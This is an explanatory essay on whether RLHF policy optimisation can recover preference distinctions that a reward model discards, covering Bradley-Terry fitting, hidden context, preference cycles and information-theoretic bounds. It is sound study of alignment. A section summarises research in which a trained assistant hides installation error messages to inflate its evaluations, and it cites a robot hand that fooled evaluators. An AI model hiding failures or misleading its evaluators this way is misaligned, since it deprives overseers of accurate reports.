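# Can policy optimisation restore distinctions that a reward model discards?

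## What does the information-loss argument claim?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model itself, learns from those judgements to score answers. Developers then train the main language model to produce high-scoring answers. The information-loss argument is that if the reward model fails to record something people care about, no amount of training against its scores can teach that thing to the main language model.

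### The two-step pipeline

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives rough dataset sizes. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the web, and tune it on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. The tuned model can answer questions and serves as the reference policy, the starting point for the later steps. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. People then compare answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and developers train the reward model on their choices. Finally, the policy writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers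 more likely.

Choices have to become scores somehow, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers a and b to one prompt, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it about 0.95. Training makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. The reward model is usually built like an ordinary language model, except that a small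 final layer outputs one number for the whole prompt and answer instead of probabilities for the next word.

In the reinforcement-learning step the policy π trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy has written, and E is the average over many such pairs. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's distribution departs from the reference policy's, and developers choose its weight β. In the plain recipe, people have left the scene by this point. Nobody compares the new answers, and the reward model's scores take the place of human judgement.

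### The premises

With that in view, the argument takes three lines.

1. During reward training, the target preferences (what the people concerned actually want) reach the policy only through the reward model's scores.
2. The scores omit some distinction, that is, a difference between outputs on which the target preferences turn.
3. Therefore the policy cannot learn that distinction.

The argument rests on an unstated assumption that computing with the scores adds no information about people's preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) write that "we can only lose information via passing through a reward model". They apply the same reasoning to the policy's own samples. An algorithm can draw any number of new answers from the policy, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they add no new data on human preferences. Swamy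 and colleagues find this puzzling because two-step training often beats training the policy directly on the comparisons, and they spend most of the paper trying to explain why.

For example, people differ on whether they want short or long answers, and whether they want candour or flattery. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and a developer trains an assistant for one user without knowing which combination that user prefers. The developer trains a reward model on the user's comparisons of answers, but the model learns only the user's preference about length. It scores answers 1 if they are the length the user likes and 0 otherwise.

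| Answer | User wants short, candid | User wants short, flattering | User wants long, candid | User wants long, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, candid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, flattering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, candid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, flattering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for a user who wants short, candid answers and a user who wants short, flattering ones are identical. Reward training therefore runs the same way for both users. With the same starting model and random draws, it produces the same policy, and one policy cannot give both users what they want. The rows also show that the short candid answer and the short flattering answer form a tie set, which is a set of outputs to the same prompt that receive the same score.

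The premise about omission is a claim about a particular reward model, and the sentence from Swamy and colleagues does not establish it. "Can only lose" means that the scores hold no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, but they may hold just as much. Omission also does not follow from a score being a single number. Suppose an answer gets 2 points for the length a user prefers and 1 point for the degree of candour that user prefers. The four answers then score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in an order that differs for each of the four users, so one number per answer records both tastes.

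In practice, a reward model is likely to omit something because it has to fit so much into one number. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the method, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things it compresses, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Disagreement among raters adds to the problem. Swamy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Bradley-Terry model is not a reasonable assumption once developers pool the choices of many raters, which they have to do at scale. These are reasons to expect some loss, but they do not identify what is lost, and Lambert's list is not a measurement.

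The premise about a single route describes the plain two-step recipe well. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the optimisation relies explicitly on reward models alone. The premise describes many current recipes less well. Lambert reports that the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed preference reward models with rewards for answers that a program can check. Even in the plain recipe, the policy starts with what it learned in pretraining.

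### Measuring what the scores leave out

Information theory supplies two quantities for saying how much is missing. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. Toss a fair coin and cover it with a hand: two outcomes are equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to find out. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten falls in between, at about 0.47 bits. In general, for a variable A whose outcomes have probabilities p,

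H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Suppose a friend peeks at the covered fair coin and reports what it shows. An honest and sharp-eyed friend's report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report carries about 0.53. A friend who never looks and answers at random delivers 0 bits. Copying the report out a thousand times, or writing a long essay on the strength of it, raises none of these figures.

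The example treats the user's preferences about length and candour as two independent fair coin flips, so the target preferences, V, have entropy H(V) of 2 bits. R is the reward model's full column of scores, not any single entry. It determines the length preference exactly but carries 0 bits about the preference for candour, so I(V;R) is 1 bit. Mutual information does not weight bits by importance, so a bit about length counts the same as a bit about whether the user would rather hear an unwelcome truth.

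The information-loss argument is about V, which is a fact about people. It does not bear on whether the policy can tell a candid answer from a flattering one, since that is a fact about outputs. For example, a policy may be able to write either a blunt or a gushing review of a poem on request, without any information about which one a particular user would choose.

A reward model can also distinguish candid answers from flattering ones without carrying information about whether its user wants candour. For example, a model could add 0.2 to every candid answer, whichever user supplied the comparisons. This would remove the ties in the table, but the scores would still carry 0 bits about this user's taste for candour, because a user who hates candour would get the same bonus. Conversely, a policy could have the information that its user wants candour and still fail to identify which of two answers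 is the candid one.

### Three readings of "cannot restore"

Suppose both premises hold. "The policy cannot learn the distinction" still has at least three meanings, and they need very different amounts of support.

The most modest version of the argument is that the policy cannot gain the missing information from the scores. The matching columns of the table already make this plausible, and it is the version most likely to be provable as a theorem. It applies only to information gained through the scores and does not cover how well the policy performs, but it holds for any training algorithm with any amount of computing power. The proof would use the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory.

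A stronger claim is that the policy cannot acquire the information at all. This is true only if the policy cannot learn about the user's preferences from anything other than the reward model, and other sources are easy to find. The user may write "don't spare my feelings" in the prompt. The pretraining text may contain a great deal about who tends to want candour and when. Developers may also train the policy directly on the human comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

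*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which the true reward lies outside the class of functions that the reward model can represent. The two-step method then returns the reference policy, which is uniform over all outputs, whatever the value of β. DPO recovers the optimal policy from preferences consistent with the true reward, so the comparisons contained the distinction and the reward model discarded it. The proof assumes that DPO has exact preference data and a policy that can represent any distribution, so it shows that this loss is possible but doesn't predict what will happen in a real training run.

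The boldest reading is that the policy cannot behave well. Here one needs some link between missing bits and bad answers, and Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives a fair idea of what such a link costs. Cao models human feedback as a chain that runs from what people want, through their private judgement, to the signals they give. The limit on mutual information follows from the chain directly. A limit on performance takes more: a list of M equally likely targets, each with its own suitable action, and a guarantee that any action fitting the wrong target incurs a loss of at least ε + Δ. Only with these in place does Cao obtain

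expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (I + log 2) / log M),

with 0 in place of the right-hand side wherever it would be negative. I is the mutual information between the target and the feedback.

The length-and-candour case fits this form if the scores replace the feedback. The loss is 1 for an answer in the wrong style and 0 for one in the right style. There are M = 4 kinds of user, so log M is 2 bits, and the scores supply 1 bit. The bound is therefore 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0, which rules out nothing, although a policy with information about length alone will miss the right style at least half the time. If users have four yes-or-no tastes instead of two and the reward model still records only one, M rises to 16, the bound rises to one half, and the best achievable miss rate is seven eighths. A bound of this type is therefore informative when people want many different things and a wrong guess incurs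 a large loss. If someone asks for the boiling point of water, candour and flattery probably lead to the same answer, so a wrong guess about the missing bit does no harm.

A policy can also behave well without information about the user, or have that information and not use it, and no bound captures this. A policy that pretraining or early tuning has made candid by default suits half of the users perfectly but holds no information about which half. When a user writes "don't spare my feelings", the prompt contains the missing bit, but a reward model that scores only length gives the policy no extra reward for acting on it.

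## Which distinctions can a reward model fail to record?

In the length-and-candour example, the reward model did not record one of the user's tastes. Real reward models can fail to record a distinction because the people comparing answers disagreed, their preferences formed a circle, they didn't see a fact that mattered, or nobody compared the relevant answers. The reason matters because DPO and other methods that don't use reward scores can still use a distinction, but only if the comparisons contained it.

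### Ties, wrong directions and weak differences

Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in that one gives the right dose and the other a wrong one, and everyone concerned wants the right dose. A reward model might score both answers at 2.0. It might score the wrong answer higher, at 2.3 to 2.0, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Or it might score the right answer only slightly higher, at 2.05 to 2.0.

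Only the tie strictly discards the distinction, because the scores would be the same whichever dose was right. Reward training therefore does not push the policy towards either dose.

If a reward model always scores the worse of two responses higher, its scores still identify the better one to anyone who knows they are reversed. But a policy trained to maximise the score learns to favour the worse response. It therefore ends up worse off than if the two responses had tied, even though the reversed scores hold more information.

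The policy can still learn from a weak but correct difference in reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that strong optimisation magnifies small gaps. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/β). For a gap of 0.05, that factor is about 1.6 at β = 0.1 and about 148 at β = 0.01. For a tie, it is 1 at any β. The formula also magnifies mistakes. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.3 in favour of the wrong dose multiplies that dose's odds by about 20.

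### People who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another randomly chosen answer from the comparison set.

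The proof is short. Training moves the score of each answer a until the win rate the model predicts for it matches the one in the data:

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer.

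Win rates do not record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and value an answer at 1 without the grant information and 0.9 with it. The other 20% value the answer at 0 without the information and 10 with it. The average value is 2.72 with the information and 0.8 without it. But four raters in five choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The comparisons and scores would be the same if the poorer students valued the answer with the information at 1,000 or at 0.1.

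The gap of 1.39 reflects that one rater in five disagreed, but not who they were or what was at stake for them. Developers could keep the raters' identities by labelling the data, but the comparisons never included the stakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, however many it receives.

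If half the raters strongly prefer blunt reviews of their poems and the other half strongly prefer gentle ones, a reward model gives the two kinds of review equal scores, just as it would if no rater had a preference. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones, but that two per person can under mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Both approaches need data that show which judgements came from the same person.

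Even when people disagree, the scores rank answers by average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note.

They also tested how much of the loss comes from using a single score. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained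 on both. However, the harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

The researchers then trained models on the pooled data to output a range of possible scores for each response, without information about which objective the raters had used. One model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when responses were scored in the ordinary way, and 13.4% when they were scored by a value near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The pooled comparisons therefore still contained evidence of the conflict, which a single score had discarded. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the figures describe the reward models only.

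### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose people compare three drafts of a wedding toast: a funny one, a moving one and a short one. A third of them prefer funny to moving, a third prefer moving to short, and a third prefer short to funny. Each person chooses at random between the other pairs. Funny then beats moving two times in three, because it is chosen by everyone who prefers it and by half of the rest. Moving beats short and short beats funny by the same margin.

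No set of scores can represent this cycle, because it would need r(funny) > r(moving) > r(short) > r(funny), which puts the funny toast above itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of two thirds requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Three such differences add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that no scalar reward can fit the preferences if the score differences they require have a non-zero sum around a loop.

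Training still produces scores. Each toast wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score and form a tie set. Suppose the groups shift slightly, so that 30% of people rank the third toast first, the funny one second and the moving one last, and the other two groups have 35% each. The moving toast then scores highest, about 0.07 above the funny one. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for these scores writes only moving toasts, although 65% of people prefer the funny toast to the moving one.

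This population comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), with different labels. Nobody in it has circular preferences, but pooling their answers produces a circle, an effect Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for circles in language models' own choices and recovers the separate orderings with a model that allows for several.

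The zero-sum rule can also fail when the preferences don't form a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. A 90% win rate corresponds to a score lead of about 2.2, so A's lead over B and B's lead over C would add up to a lead of 4.4 for A over C, which implies a win rate of nearly 99%. The fitted scores rank the three correctly but cannot match all three win rates.

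Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the single score. Their preference model takes two answers at once and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first, so nothing forces the three toasts into a line. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

The result is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the 30/35/35 population, this policy writes the funny toast 35% of the time, the moving one 35% and the short one 30%. Computing the equilibrium exactly is impractical for a language model, so during training the policy competes against a blend of its current and initial versions. Munos and colleagues tested this method on a text-summarisation task.

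A pairwise model still averages over people, so it would miss the stakes in the Pell Grant case just as a reward model does. Halpern and colleagues describe a bound on how much such gaps can reduce average satisfaction. The bound is on the ratio of the best achievable average to the average a method delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. It depends on η, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their satisfaction. For a reward model optimised without a KL penalty, the ratio is at least about η when η is large, and could grow as fast as η². Nash learning keeps it to about η/2, which is the best any method can do from one comparison per person.

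### Facts the evaluator could not see

Even a single evaluator with perfectly consistent preferences can give misleading comparisons. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The assistant can discard error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. If the log has no message about a package, the assistant may have skipped the package, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error.

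Suppose an evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and suppose the outcomes have these values:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation skipped | No message | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installation failed openly | Error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | No message | −6 | −0.6 |

The evaluator scores an empty log by averaging the values of the events that may have produced it, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Skipping the installation and hiding a failure therefore get the same score and form a tie set. The open failure and the hidden one are ranked in the wrong order. Even a reward model that could read every command would learn these scores, because its training labels depend only on the log.

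Lang and colleagues prove that this affects the policy in predictable ways. Their proof assumes that each log follows deterministically from what happened, that the policy that maximises the scores is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not maximise the scores. Compared with the truly best policy, the score-maximising one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads the evaluator to overestimate it more, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it reduces the evaluator's underestimation but performs worse as a result, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. The result also covers DPO, because the comparisons it trains on are misleading.

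Developers can correct for this in some cases by working out what the evaluator believed, but Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of those beliefs can leave some values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two cases. In the example with the overlong log, by contrast, the comparisons determine everything. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the comparisons would not determine the answer.

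An evaluator can usually read a chatbot's whole answer but may still be unable to judge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the analysis to such evaluators, for example someone reading an attempted proof without the mathematics to check it. It also collects cases from earlier experiments. In one, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. In others, people short of time or expertise overrated language models' answers and code.

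### Answers nobody compared

People compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a policy could write, and the reward model has to generalise from their choices to the rest. If no pair in the data differs only in whether a citation is real, the score gap between a real citation and an invented one depends on what the model learned from other pairs. The comparisons alone do not determine whether the real citation scores slightly higher, the same or lower.

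Even when people compare two answers directly, a reward model may not learn which one they prefer. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, and is trained on comparisons between three answers of 100, 110 and 200 words. Everyone prefers the 200-word answer to the other two. Everyone also prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one, because the extra ten words are false. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit is about 3.6 points per hundred words. The false answer therefore scores 0.36 more than the true 100-word answer, and the model predicts that 59% of people would prefer it, although nobody does. This happens because the two comparisons with large differences in length outweigh the one with a small difference.

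Real reward models use far richer features than length, but the same conflict can arise whenever one set of parameters has to score everything. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any training loss in a broad family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, there are cases in which everyone prefers one answer but a reward model that is linear in its features scores the other higher. The theorem assumes complete comparisons, so collecting more of them would not prevent these failures. It does not estimate how common they are.

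The choice of answers to compare also affects the scores. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B has an average win rate of 70% against the other two and A has 60%, so B gets the higher score even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the failures to expect from pooling preferences this way. Munos and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model scores an answer against the others in its training data, whereas a pairwise model's output essentially does not depend on which other answers were included.

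### Losses that do no harm

Some missing information makes no difference to the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this. A developer cannot use the data to distinguish between reward functions that would have produced the same comparisons. If all of these functions lead to the same best policy, a developer who wants that policy loses nothing by learning the wrong reward function.

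A reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't learn a constant added to every score for that prompt. Suppose someone asks an impossible question and people compare two poor answers to it. The reward model can learn from their choices which answer is less bad, but not that both are bad. This doesn't change the best policy, with or without a KL penalty, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the expected reward on that prompt by 10 whatever the policy does. The missing constant would matter to a developer who used the scores for something else, such as deciding which answers to withhold.

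In tasks with several steps, rewards can also move between steps without changing the best policy. A coding agent might gain a point for reaching the halfway stage and lose it when it leaves that stage. If later rewards are not discounted, every completed task has the same total reward as before. Skalse and colleagues study the general form, potential shaping, in which the bonuses and penalties cancel over a whole run.

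Doubling all the scores leaves the best policy unchanged only when there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. Noise in people's choices helps to determine the scale of the scores, because under the Bradley-Terry model a 90% win rate indicates a larger gap than a 60% one. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of the outcomes. That is enough to pick the best of three known outcomes, but not to decide between taking the middle outcome for certain and gambling on an even chance of the best or the worst.

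Giving two bad answers the same reward is harmless if the policy always gives the best answer. Training rarely produces such a policy, and the KL penalty by design leaves some probability on worse answers. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the best one.

Whether a lost distinction matters can also depend on where the policy runs. Suppose developers train a coding agent on machines where deleted files always go to a recycle bin. The comparisons provide no information about permanent deletion, but how the reward model would score it doesn't matter on those machines. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on an action's outcome, and the action has different effects in a new environment, many kinds of data place no constraint on its expected reward there. On a machine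 without a recycle bin, the learned reward for deleting a file could therefore take any value.

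## What does the data-processing inequality prove about the training pipeline?

If a reward model misses a distinction, for whatever reason, the data-processing inequality limits how much of that distinction training on the scores can restore. The theorem is about chains of random variables, so to apply it we have to write the training pipeline as a chain and check that the pipeline behaves like one.

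### The chain and the proof

As before, V stands for the target preferences and R for the reward model, now meaning the whole function that scores any answer to any prompt. With D for the recorded comparisons and Π for the final policy, the plain two-step recipe becomes

V → D → R → Π.

A sequence A → B → C is a Markov chain if C depends on A only through B, so that someone who already knows B can't predict C any better by learning A. In the game of telephone, if each player hears only the player before, the first player's words can affect what the third player whispers only through what the second player heard. Describing the training pipeline as a Markov chain means claiming that two users whose comparisons produce the same reward model have the same chances of ending up with any given policy.

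The proof needs one more quantity. Conditional mutual information, I(V;Π|R), is the number of bits that Π adds about V for someone who already knows R:

I(V;Π|R) = H(V|R) − H(V|R,Π).

Mutual information is never negative, even though a single observation can make someone less certain. A test result may lower a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis from 90% to 50%, but averaged over all the results the test could give, the doctor's uncertainty cannot rise.

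Now consider how much R and Π together reveal about V. Someone could learn R first and then Π, or Π first and then R, and the total is the same in either order. This is the chain rule for mutual information:

I(V;R,Π) = I(V;R) + I(V;Π|R) = I(V;Π) + I(V;R|Π).

Both versions come from splitting the total fall in uncertainty, H(V) − H(V|R,Π), into two steps. Because V reaches Π only through R, the policy adds nothing for someone who knows the reward model, and I(V;Π|R) is 0. This leaves

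I(V;R) = I(V;Π) + I(V;R|Π).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(V;Π) is at most I(V;R). The same steps applied to V → D → R show that I(V;R) is at most I(V;D). Together they give

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R) ≤ I(V;D) ≤ H(V).

The proof holds for any training algorithm. The identity above the inequality also shows that the reinforcement-learning step loses exactly I(V;R|Π) bits of information about V, which someone could still learn from the scores after studying the finished policy.

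### Why the target preferences have to be random

If V has only one possible value, its entropy H(V) is 0. Every term in the inequality is then 0, and the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 0, which holds however well or badly the policy suits people.

The information-loss argument is about how the trained model would vary with human preferences, although it can sound like a claim about one model and one set of preferences. Suppose Ann wants short, candid answers and her assistant always gives them. Whether the assistant carries information about her preferences depends on what the same training would have produced for Ben, who wants long, flattering ones. If Ben would have got the same assistant, it carries no information about Ann's preferences and matches them only by luck.

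V therefore has to be a list of possible preferences with a probability for each. The probabilities can describe a population the user comes from, a developer's uncertainty about a single user, or uncertainty about what people in general want, even if that question has only one true answer.

The amount of information lost depends on the choice of probabilities. If 90% of users want candour, a reward model that misses this preference loses its entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if users were evenly split.

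### The training loop

Reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and each policy update changes the answers that the reward model scores next. This seems to require an arrow from Π back to R.

If the reward model R is the whole scoring function and developers freeze it before the training loop starts, the policy affects which answers get scored, but not what score any answer would get.

Let W0 be the initial weights, the numbers that define the policy before reward training. Let N be the noise, which covers everything else that varies between training runs, such as the random draws that pick each word and the order of the prompts. In the first round, W0 and N determine the answers, R determines their scores, and the algorithm turns all of this into new weights. These are a function of R, W0 and N. The second round starts from the new weights, so its result is again a function of R, W0 and N.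 However many rounds follow,

Π = f(R, W0, N),

where f is the entire training program. Someone with R, W0 and N could rerun the program and get the same policy, so the policy cannot reveal more about V than those three reveal together:

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R,W0,N) = I(V;R) + I(V;W0,N|R).

The last term is 0 exactly when W0 and the noise N add no information about V once R is known. In that case, the policy cannot carry more information about V than the scores R do. If they do add some, a training program that simply stored copies of R, W0 and N in the policy would exceed this limit.

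The words "for someone who already knows R" matter because the scores and the initial weights can together reveal a user's taste even when neither does so alone. Suppose early tuning leaves the model with a verbal habit. Depending on a random seed, it opens candid answers with "Well" and flattering ones with "So", or the other way round. The reward model trained on a user's comparisons learns to score only the opening word. The scores alone reveal which word this user's reward model favours but not whether the user wants candour, and the initial weights alone reveal which word goes with candour but nothing about the user. Training the policy to use the favoured word more often still makes it more candid for a user who wants candour and more flattering for one who wants flattery. The final policy carries 1 bit of information about this taste, although the scores alone carry 0 bits.

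This can happen because the reward model depends on the initial weights too. In practice it often does. As Swamy and colleagues note, developers often build the reward model from the same saved weights as the policy, and the answers that people compare may also come from that model. The simplest remedy is to treat W0 as known, since the developer has the file. If the noise is independent of everything else, the inequality becomes

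I(V;Π|W0) ≤ I(V;R|W0).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 bit, because anyone who knows the model's habit can infer the user's taste from the scores. This limit doesn't include any information W0 already contains about V, for instance from pretraining text that people wrote.

Noise from a random-number generator is independent of people's preferences, but developers can make it depend on them without changing the reward model. If a developer trains eight policies with different seeds and the user picks a favourite, the chosen seed depends on the user's preferences. Choosing one of eight can add up to 3 bits of information. Asking people which value of β gives the best policy adds information in the same way. Prompts can also carry information about preferences. If the user's own messages serve as training prompts, a request such as "don't spare my feelings" reaches the policy without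 passing through the reward model's scores.

Some developers also collect new comparisons partway through training and retrain the reward model. R must then stand for all the reward models used in the run, and the limit rises to the number of bits they carry together.

### One bit out of two

In the length-and-candour example, V has four equally likely values, so it holds 2 bits of information, and R keeps 1 of them. If the initial weights and the noise add no information about V, no policy trained on R can carry more than 1 bit about V.

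The inequality also applies to each part of V separately. The scores carry 0 bits about the taste for candour, so the policy also carries 0 bits about it. No training method could replace the policy's bit about length with one about candour.

To turn missing bits into mistakes, one can use Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess. Suppose someone studies the finished policy and guesses which of M kinds of user supplied the comparisons, and let e be the probability that the guess is wrong. A two-part message would correct any mistake. The first part reports whether the guess was right, which takes h(e) bits on average, where

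h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

When the guess was wrong, the second part picks out the true kind from the other M − 1, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after studying the policy cannot be larger than the message that removes it, so

H(V|Π) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1).

The kind of user starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the policy carries at most 1 bit about it, so H(V|Π) is at least 1 bit. With M = 4, log₂(M − 1) is about 1.58. At e = 0.19 the right-hand side is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, and a smaller e would bring it below 1. So nobody can guess the kind of user from the policy with an error rate below about 0.19. The simplified version in Cao's theorem gives a lower bound of 0 for the same case because it rounds h(e) up to 1 bit and log₂ 3 up to log₂ 4.

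The true minimum is much higher, at 0.5, because the scores leave two kinds of user equally likely. Fano's inequality misses this because it uses only the number of missing bits, and one missing bit can take very different forms:

| What the scores reveal | Chances of the four kinds of user, given the scores | Uncertainty left | Best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred length, exactly | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
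| Both tastes, with occasional errors | 0.81, 0.063, 0.063, 0.063 | 1 bit | 19% |

The second row describes a reward model that indicates the right kind of user 81% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong kinds at random. It also carries 1 bit, and its error rate of 0.19 is the lowest that Fano's inequality allows. So no general lower bound on the error rate that assumes only 1 bit can be higher than 0.19.

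Users would notice the difference. Each style of answer is right for one kind of user, so a policy's choice of style is in effect a guess about which kind of user it is answering. A policy trained on the occasionally mistaken scores could give 81% of users the style they want, compared with only 50% for one trained on the length-only scores, even though both sets of scores carry the same number of bits.

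### When the pipeline loses nothing

The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on the information a pipeline can preserve, and a pipeline can reach that limit. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which no information is lost. It treats fitting the reward model as encoding human preferences into scores, and reinforcement learning as decoding those scores into a policy.

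The pipeline is meant to encode p_H, the distribution of answers that an idealised person would write if their behaviour perfectly matched people's collective preferences. Qiu and colleagues use p_H to define a true reward r_H, such that the probability of each answer is proportional to e^(β·r_H). They treat the comparisons as noisy measurements of differences in r_H. The reward model and the policy trained on it are therefore random, because a different sample of comparisons would have produced different scores.

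Qiu and colleagues prove that as the number of comparisons grows without limit, the differences between the reward model's scores converge to the differences in r_H. They also prove that the policy converges to p_H, provided that it maximises expected reward plus a correctly weighted entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over many answers. They use β for both this weight and the one in the definition of r_H, but the formulas in their proof match that definition only if one weight is the reciprocal of the other.

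This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because it describes the case where the two sides are equal. But the theorem reaches that case by ruling out most of the ways in which reward models miss things. It assumes that a single r_H generates all the comparisons, which excludes circular preferences and raters who want different things. It also assumes that the reward model converges to r_H, although its stated condition requires only that the variance of one answer's score, given another answer's score, falls to zero as data accumulate. A reward model that scores every answer 0 meets this condition before seeing any data, and a length-only model would meet it once its scores settled down, but neither converges to r_H. The proof excludes both by treating the reward model as a roughly unbiased estimate of r_H, which also excludes any reward model that ignores candour.

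The decoding half is more useful for the information-loss argument, because a similar calculation works for the KL penalty. Anyone who has the reference policy and the ideal policy, and knows β, can recover the score gap from the factor e^(gap/β) by which their odds differ:

r(a) − r(b) = β · [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))].

This method recovers the score difference between any two answers, provided the reference policy gives both some probability. An ideal policy under a KL penalty therefore keeps all the information in the score differences, and anything it lacks was already missing from the reward model.

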